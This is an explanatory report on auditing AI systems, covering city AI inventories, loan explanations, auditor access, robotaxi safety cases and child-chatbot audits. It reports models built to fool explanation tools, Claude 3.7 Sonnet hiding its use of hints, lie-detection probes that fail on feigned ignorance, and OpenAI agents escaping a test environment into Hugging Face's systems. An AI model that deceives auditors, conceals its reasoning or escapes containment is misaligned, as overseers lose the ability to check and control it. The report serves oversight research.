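The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. Of the 58 New York City agencies that took part, 19 reported tools and 39, including the Housing Authority and the Department of Probation, reported none. As with employers that publish no hiring audit, outsiders cannot tell which of the 39 really have nothing to report.

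One of the better entries describes a model that the city's child welfare agency uses to rank families by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter within 12 months. The ranking helps staff decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. The entry gives the source and size of the training data and explains that someone meets the family before offering a voucher. It doesn't include figures on how often the model is wrong or how it ranks families of different races. A family that missed out on a voucher could learn from the entry that the model exists, but not its own ranking.

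Local Law 35 doesn't require agencies to disclose contract terms or what they paid, as a city official confirmed at a hearing summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). One tool on the list uses security cameras to detect people entering restricted areas, and Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) notes that the cameras' locations are also unclear.

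In 2023, the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026 found that the city's technology office had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary.

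The technology office replied that it was reviewing the findings and pointed to the record number of tools on its latest list. The record doesn't answer the criticism, because the number would also rise if agencies used more AI and reported the same fraction of it. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to evaluate the agencies' tools and set up a way for people to complain. By the time of the audit, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

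Self-reported inventories can miss AI systems, as New York State's did. Only 13 of about 100 state agencies listed any AI, reporting 19 programs in total. The state's technology office did not validate their answers, and its head guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, the journalist Zou (2026) then compared the inventory with contracts and public statements. The inventory did not mention the face recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. It listed a threat-monitoring service for the state's homeland security department but not for the State Police, which also uses it.

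Governments could do this kind of cross-check themselves by comparing each agency's report with its software purchases. The comparison would miss tools that staff build, such as New York's model for housing vouchers, so auditors would also need to visit some agencies that report nothing.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know why, and whether the decision can be changed. Suppose a lender uses this formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 50:

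score = 20 + income in thousands of pounds + 2 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

Amira earns £30,000, has lived at her address for a year and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 20 + 30 + 2 − 10 = 42, so the lender turns her down.

A feature attribution divides the difference between her score and a reference score among the features. The average applicant in this example scores 61.

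| Feature | Amira | Average applicant | Points Amira loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £34,000 | 4 |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Score | 42 | 61 | 19 |

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Amira would have got the loan if she had earned £8,000 more, lived at her address for four more years or had no missed payment.

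All of this is accurate, but it might not help her appeal. Suppose the missed payment belongs to the previous tenant, and with the record corrected she would score 52 and get the loan. If the lender tells her only that she needed an income of £38,000, she has a true explanation but no reason to suspect an error. The attribution mentions missed payments, but it lists her short time at the address first, and she can do nothing about that. Neither explanation shows whether years at an address are a sensible test of creditworthiness, or whether the rule shuts out recent immigrants. To find out, someone would have to compare the results of many applicants.

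To appeal, Amira needs to see the data the lender held about her, know where it came from and reach a person who can correct the decision. The EU's Court of Justice moved some way towards this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their personal data led to the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, though Amira's case shows why a single one chosen by the lender may not be.

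An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its result. With a formula as simple as the lender's, the arithmetic is exact, but the reasons still depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with someone who earns £34,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has never missed a payment, Amira loses 10 points for her missed payment and only 2 for her address. The missed payment is now the main reason for her refusal, even though the model is the same.

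For complex models, software has to estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, feed the model many altered versions of an application and measure how the results change. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest owner can exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the artificial ones and did not discriminate on them, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. Even when the owner is honest, different methods often identify different features as the most important for the same decision.

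A chatbot's account of its own reasoning can be unfaithful too. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used hints they had put in test questions, its explanation mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what a model did.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model simple enough to read. This makes individual decisions easier to check, but it doesn't explain everything. Smart Check was such a model, and nobody has fully worked out why its bias reversed.

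### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This is enough to measure error rates and differences between groups, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen queries and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 queries without a failure, a service that handles a million requests a day could still be failing 1,000 times a day.

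Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can see a model's internal calculations can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and investigate the causes of a failure. One who can retrain the model slightly may uncover abilities that don't appear in normal use. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, design documents and the developer's own test results.

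| Access | What an auditor can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Error rates and gaps between groups on the inputs tried | Rare failures, causes, and whether the public gets the same system |
| Training data and records of use | Faulty labels, missing groups, what happened to real people | How the model will treat new kinds of cases |
| Model internals | Possible causes of failures, signs of false answers, hidden abilities | Whether the system's purpose is legitimate and its results are good for people |
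| Documents and staff | Who chose the goal, what they knew and who can stop the system | Whether the system works as they describe |

One kind of access to a system doesn't necessarily include the others. In the American health-care case, researchers found the bias by comparing risk scores with medical records, and access to the model's internals alone could not have replaced those records. Robodebt's weakness was in the lawyers' advice, so an auditor who had all the code but no documents might have missed it.

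Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far access, data and compute can make up for one another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The probe's size stood in for the auditor's computing power. The results come from experiments on three tasks, so they are not general laws.

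The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, using 1,650 small models made for the purpose. More queries typically cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was large enough to use them, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A regulator checking selection rates could let a company keep its model private in exchange for more queries.

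That bargain would fail if the developer might cheat. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

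The third task was to detect lies by four language models. On average, training on 3,000 transcripts without any internals gave a score of 0.90, slightly worse than training on 100 transcripts with a single internal layer (0.92). Using both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer raised the score to 0.98, and deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But the probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. With the most data and access, they scored 0.99 on lies of that kind and only 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data, such as a model pretending not to know something dangerous. More access sometimes made the results on new kinds of lies worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted peculiarities of their training examples.

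Goyal and colleagues therefore support Casper and colleagues only in part. Access to internals can be essential, but requiring it for every audit would add little to some audits and create false confidence in others. The researchers also had an advantage that real auditors lack, because they knew the right answers and could train the probes on them. But a real auditor may have better methods than these probes, such as posing as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers.

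### Letting auditors in without giving secrets away

Companies have good reasons to limit access. As Goyal and colleagues point out, people can use even ordinary queries to work out features of a commercial model, extract parts of its training data or train a cheaper copy on its answers. Training data and logs may also contain personal information. Public bodies often argue that publishing the details of a fraud model would help people avoid detection. This is a reason to withhold the threshold and the exact features, but not the error rates, because learning that a benefits office's model wrongly flags a quarter of honest applicants, for example, does not help anyone cheat.

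One solution is for auditors to work on the owner's premises, where they can inspect the system but not copy it. This protects confidentiality, but the owner may still have a great deal of control over the investigation. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was a six-day visit by three researchers to OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report.

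Casper and colleagues suggest a remote version, in which auditors run their own tests on the owner's computers through an interface that lets them study the model's internals without downloading the model. This gives auditors more freedom to follow up on unexpected results, though the owner has to build the interface and guard it against leaks.

A cheaper option is for the owner to run the auditor's queries and return the results, as Amsterdam did for journalists who could not see individual welfare records. This protects privacy well, but the second experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows how little an auditor can tell from the answers alone if the owner is dishonest. The auditor can reduce the risk by sending some of the same queries to the public version of the service without warning. The owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of the model before seeing the questions, so that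 it cannot substitute another one unnoticed. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that an agreed calculation was run on a particular model and dataset. These proofs reveal neither the model nor the dataset, but they can't show that the dataset was a fair sample.

When the owner and an outsider cannot agree on what to disclose, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. The company avoids revealing everything to a competitor posing as a customer, but the process is slow and expensive for someone seeking a €10 phone contract.

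Audit reports should also state what the auditor could not see. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed "audit cards" for this purpose in 2025, which would give the type and level of access along with other basic facts about an evaluation. Readers of a card for the Hugging Face investigation would have seen at once that the investigators could not query the model at the centre of it.

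## How can an AI product be shown to be safe before and after it is sold?

Safety engineers gather evidence that a product's remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use, then monitor the product in service to check whether they were right. They work this way because even an auditor with every kind of access cannot prove that a product will never injure anyone. This approach has been tested more fully on driverless taxis than on any other AI product. Waymo, the largest American operator, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in November 2026 it recalled its whole fleet over two faults, one of which it had already tried to fix in June.

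### From intended use to recall

Suppose a firm wants to run driverless taxis in an American city where drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The firm first states the intended use, which is to carry passengers on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day and night, but not in snow. The evidence it gathers will apply only within those limits. Defining the intended use is much harder for a chatbot or a talking toy, because users can raise any subject.

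The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the product could injure someone. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's method of looking for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The hypothetical taxi might pass a stopped school bus while a child is crossing because a van hides the stop arm, the software mistakes the bus for a parked one, or a remote worker advising the taxi misreads the scene.

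The firm then decides how much risk to accept, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. It expects its taxis to meet 200,000 stopped school buses a year and accepts one illegal pass in 10,000, or 20 a year. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, the taxis would hit one child every 50 years. The industry's standards define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", so whoever sets the accepted rate makes a moral judgement, and parents in the city might well choose a lower rate.

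The firm tests the taxi in simulation, on a closed track and then on public roads with a human ready to take over. It puts the results into a safety case, which the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The main claim here is that, within the stated limits, the taxi illegally passes at most one in 10,000 stopped school buses.

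| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi recognises a stopped school bus | 30,000 varied test encounters without a failure | The simulator leaves out low sun or the city's older buses |
| It stays stopped until the arm folds in | Track tests with real buses and child-sized dummies | The dummies all cross at the same speed |
| Remote staff cannot tell it to go | Engineers tried to override the stop and failed | A later update changes what staff can do |
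| The firm would find out about a failure | Footage from cameras on buses, compared with the taxis' logs | Some buses have no camera |

*Risk Management Core*, a 2023 paper on automated driving, calls for a safety case to include a primary argument that the evidence supports the claim and a confidence argument for trusting the primary one. People who want to launch a product tend to look for evidence in its favour. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern and hope that publishing Waymo's method will reduce it. But their paper explains how Waymo builds a safety case without setting out the case itself, so readers can't check whether the evidence supports the claims.

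After launch, the firm logs every stopped bus its taxis meet and reports illegal passes to the regulator. It should decide in advance how many illegal passes would make it keep the taxis off the road during school runs. Five or more in a month would be a sensible threshold, because taxis that were only just meeting the limit would reach it in about 3% of months. If the firm finds a safety defect, it has to recall the vehicles, which for a driverless taxi usually means updating the software.

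### What a run of clean tests proves

The figure of 30,000 tests comes from the 3/*n* rule, which also limits what an auditor can learn from black-box queries. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean run would still happen one time in 20:

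(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 30,000 tests and no failures, the bound is one failure in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need roughly 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing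 the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. A maker can therefore measure common harms before selling a product but has to rely on other evidence for the rarest and worst ones.

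### When the tests are not independent

The rule assumes that each test is drawn independently from the conditions the product will meet in use. Driving seldom meets this assumption, because failures depend on context. Suppose a taxi completes 3 million miles in dry weather without a failure, which gives a bound of one failure per million miles for dry weather only. In heavy rain, where nobody has tested it, it fails once every 10,000 miles. If 5% of its miles in service are in heavy rain, it will fail about once every 200,000 miles overall, five times as often as the dry-weather bound allows.

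Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. A firm might simulate 30 situations with 100 small variations of each, for a total of 3,000 encounters. If the software nearly always behaves the same way within a situation, the firm has learned about as much as it would from 30 independent tests, and the bound is close to 10% instead of 0.1%. A fleet shares its software, so a flaw in one car is usually present in thousands of others. An update can also introduce new flaws, so it is unclear how many of the miles driven before it still count as evidence.

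Developers try to get around this by deliberately testing difficult situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo requires its software to do about as well as the model or better in each group of scenarios, so good results at quiet junctions can't make up for poor ones with cyclists. The paper acknowledges that the method still depends on somebody having thought of the right scenarios.

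### The Cruise collision and what regulators heard

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 illustrates how hard it can be to show that an AI product is safe. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally a safety measure, but a hazard analysis would have had to cover the cases where it could hurt someone.

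Cruise then gave an incomplete account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. At a video meeting the next morning, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account in a report ten days after the crash.

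California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a compliance programme and report to prosecutors each year for three years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. NHTSA had the evidence within a day only because it had the video as well as the company's description. Any monitoring scheme that relies on the maker's reports also needs an independent record, such as video.

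### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Waymo has published much more about its driving than its competitors have about theirs. Two recent comparisons favour its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The other comparison is Waymo's own, with figures from its safety data page.

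| | Insurance Institute | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Those with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most |
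| Main results | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded from the human figures |

Crash reports on driverless cars include scrapes that people would never report, so the institute's researchers had to make them comparable with the data on human drivers. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driver. They then read each remaining description and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

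The judgement about calling the police is subjective, but Waymo's method avoids it and produces a similar result. Its weak point is that it raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which explains a little of the difference because fewer people could get hurt. But airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes in which an airbag deployed were also down by 82%.

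The results vary by city. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. The comparison covers only Waymo and provides little evidence about snow or freeways. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that firms must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can cover every company that reports, but it cannot show how frequent crashes are.

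Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. If fatal crashes count regardless of blame, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and it includes them among serious injuries instead. Its percentages imply three crashes in that category, where human drivers would have had about 58.

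This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the drivers around them. But Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

### Faults that came back

Waymo also hired an outside auditor, the German testing company TÜV SÜD, to examine how it manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and found that the process met an international standard and an industry guide. Waymo does not report that anyone independently reran the driving tests. Such an audit can show that a company has an orderly process for deciding whether its cars are safe, but it cannot show that the company's decisions are correct.

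An earlier TÜV SÜD review did include driving, and confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars could recognise instructions from police officers (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program*, 2024). Two years later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The review may still have been correct, because the software had changed since then and real officers at a chaotic junction may signal less clearly than those on a test track.

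The other recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026 and that the company recalled more than 3,800 cars in June. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until it shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets.

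Waymo had also updated its software to stop its cars passing school buses. It finished the update on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that recall on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update may still have made a difference, because Waymo's fleet had grown and more people were looking for violations. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, which is why the hypothetical firm logs every bus.

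Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the school-bus cases or at the freeway closure, so none of these failures would appear in its crash statistics. A car can have an excellent injury record and still pass a school bus in a way that will eventually kill a child. Regulators need both crash statistics and records of failures that cause no crash, and they should treat a repair as a new claim that has to pass its own tests.

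### Medical AI that changes after approval

Software updates raise the same difficulty in medicine. The maker of an AI product that flags suspected strokes on brain scans can improve it by retraining it on new scans, but each significant change would normally need another review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA allowed every update without review, the product in use would soon differ from the one it originally approved. But reviewing every update might make patients wait months for a better version.

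A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

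For the stroke software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models. The maker would test each new version on 1,000 scans not used in training, 200 of them from stroke patients. It would release the new version only if the software found at least 184 of the 200 strokes (92%) and did no worse than the old version for any age group or scanner. The plan would not let the maker extend the software to children, because that would change its intended use.

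Such a plan requires the maker to choose its pass mark before seeing the results, as Amsterdam did with its measure of bias. It gives less protection against unplanned changes. A hospital may buy different scanners or start treating older patients, and the software can become less accurate even though its code is the same. The maker also runs the tests itself, so the FDA depends on the maker's honesty and choice of scans.

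Recalls suggest that some AI medical devices reach hospitals with faults that better testing might have caught. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests of how well a device works on patients or patient data.

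The 6% could be low because the devices are safe or because hospitals miss errors. A recall can also be a sign that a company monitors its product well. Most of these devices were authorised without a change plan, so the figures cannot show whether such plans work.

### Does caution cost lives?

Safety checks before sale take time, and people may die while waiting for a better product. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of American state highway safety offices, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo estimates that its cars have already avoided 841 injury crashes.

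But the model's conclusion depends on the cars being safer, and nobody can be sure of that at the start. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. To see what such a staged release gains and loses, suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year, and driverless taxis could drive 10% of their miles instead. The table shows the change in serious crashes over the first year.

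| Decision | If the taxis halve the crash rate | If they double it |
|---|---|---|
| Release them fully (10% of miles) | 5 fewer | 10 more |
| Release them in stages (1% of miles at first) | 0.5 fewer | 1 more |
| Keep them off the road | No change | No change |

If the taxis are good, starting small leads to 4.5 crashes that a full release would have prevented, and if they are bad, it avoids 9 extra crashes. On these figures, a full release is the better choice for the first year only if the chance that the taxis are good is above two in three. After Waymo's 271 million miles, the chance seems well above that for its cars on the city streets they already serve. It was not that high when the service began, and it may not be for a new company or for driving in snow.

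Staged release works only if the early stage produces useful evidence about safety. At 1% of the miles, human drivers would have about one serious crash a year, far too few for a useful comparison. The operator and the regulator therefore have to track events that happen more often, such as minor collisions, illegal passes and wrong turns into closed lanes, and agree beforehand how many would halt the expansion. The regulator also needs the power to restrict only the part of the service that is failing. California's order in November 2026 kept Waymo off the freeways but let it continue operating in the cities, where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

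## Can chatbots used by children be audited for safety?

Auditors cannot list in advance everything a child might say to a chatbot, and a child may keep talking to it for months. They can test a chatbot by simulating such conversations and counting the harmful replies. Researchers published small tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026 and found many failures, but their methods differed too much to compare the results. A California law signed in September 2026 will require independent child-safety audits of large companies' chatbots, with the first due by 2029. It gives auditors access to a company's documents but does not require them to test the chatbot themselves.

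### What families and states allege

Much of the public evidence of harm comes from lawsuits, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the claims. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods. OpenAI denies causing his death and has told the court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of what ChatGPT said could be accurate, because a chatbot can give out a crisis number and still make things worse later in the same conversation.

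In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that two of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involved minors. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The litigation was still under way on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

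Families had earlier sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Two of the suits concerned children who died by suicide: Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of these cases. The cases settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18.

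On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which bar a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want financial penalties and changes to the product. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and points to parental controls and a version for teenagers introduced in August.

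The number of lawsuits makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some of them repeat the same allegations. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by parents. The states have a recent precedent in New Mexico, where a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million. That verdict concerned social media, so it isn't evidence of what ChatGPT did.

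### How an audit would work

An auditor examining a companion app that many 13-year-olds use would first write down which replies are forbidden and which are required.

| What the child reveals | The reply must | The reply must not |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide, stated or hinted at | Take them seriously, give a crisis line and encourage the child to tell an adult | Discuss methods, approve of the idea or offer to keep it secret |
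| A plan to stop taking prescribed medicine | Suggest talking to a parent or doctor | Help the child hide it |
| A wish to stay home and chat instead of seeing friends | Encourage the child to go | Claim to understand the child better than friends do |
| Romantic feelings for the chatbot | Decline and explain that it is a computer program | Play along |

Some rules are harder to apply than these. California's new law requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery", and two careful people could disagree about whether a reply counts. The auditor therefore needs examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and should report how often raters agree.

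Experimenting on distressed children would be wrong, so adults or another AI model play the child. Each character has an age, a situation and a plan for what to reveal and when. For example, one might ask for help with homework on Monday, mention a bully on Wednesday and say on Friday that nothing matters any more. The auditor runs each story many times because a chatbot can answer the same message differently. If children normally have the app's memory of earlier chats switched on, the auditor leaves it on too.

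Raters then score the whole transcripts. If there are thousands of conversations, an AI model will probably do most of the scoring, and its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 conversations contain a harmful reply. If the scoring model catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, the audit will count about 28 failures, a rate of 2.8% instead of 2%. The two harmful conversations it misses could be the worst ones. People should read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest.

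The auditor also has to check how the app identifies children. If the app has 100,000 child users and 900,000 adult users, and its age detection misses 10% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children, then 10,000 children get the adult version and 45,000 adults face restrictions. If the software estimates age from behavior, the auditor cannot measure these rates reliably with invented accounts and needs data from real users whose ages are known. Crisis referral is simpler to test, because the auditor can check whether the phone number works in the child's country and how long a warning takes to reach a parent.

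Finally, the auditor reads the company's incident logs, because simulated conversations cover only dangers that somebody thought of. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not alerted the police, and it found the attacker's second account only after the shooting. An auditor with access to the logs could have asked how OpenAI decides when to call the police and how easily banned users return.

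### Why the length of the conversation matters

The simplest safety test is to send a chatbot one alarming message and score the reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation got longer. That year, Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for children, and Stanford University's Brainstorm lab tested four leading chatbots and found that they generally handled explicit statements about self-harm well but missed warning signs spread over a longer chat.

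One reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. If it has agreed with a child's gloomy view of the world for 100 messages, those messages influence the next reply. Researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, quoted by the California committee, describe a loop in which the chatbot reinforces a person's harmful beliefs and the person's messages then push the chatbot further in the same direction. Children may also reveal their distress gradually, so that no single message resembles those in the test.

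A longer conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among 200 is 18%. For a second chatbot whose rate rises to 1% after the first 50 replies, the chance is 79%. Testing each chatbot with 1,000 single messages would produce about one harmful reply from each, so it would not reveal the difference.

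Auditors should therefore report how many conversations contain a harmful reply at several conversation lengths, such as 10, 50 and 200 replies. This takes a lot of testing. If 300 independent conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule, and at 200 replies each, auditors would have 60,000 replies to score.

### What published tests have found

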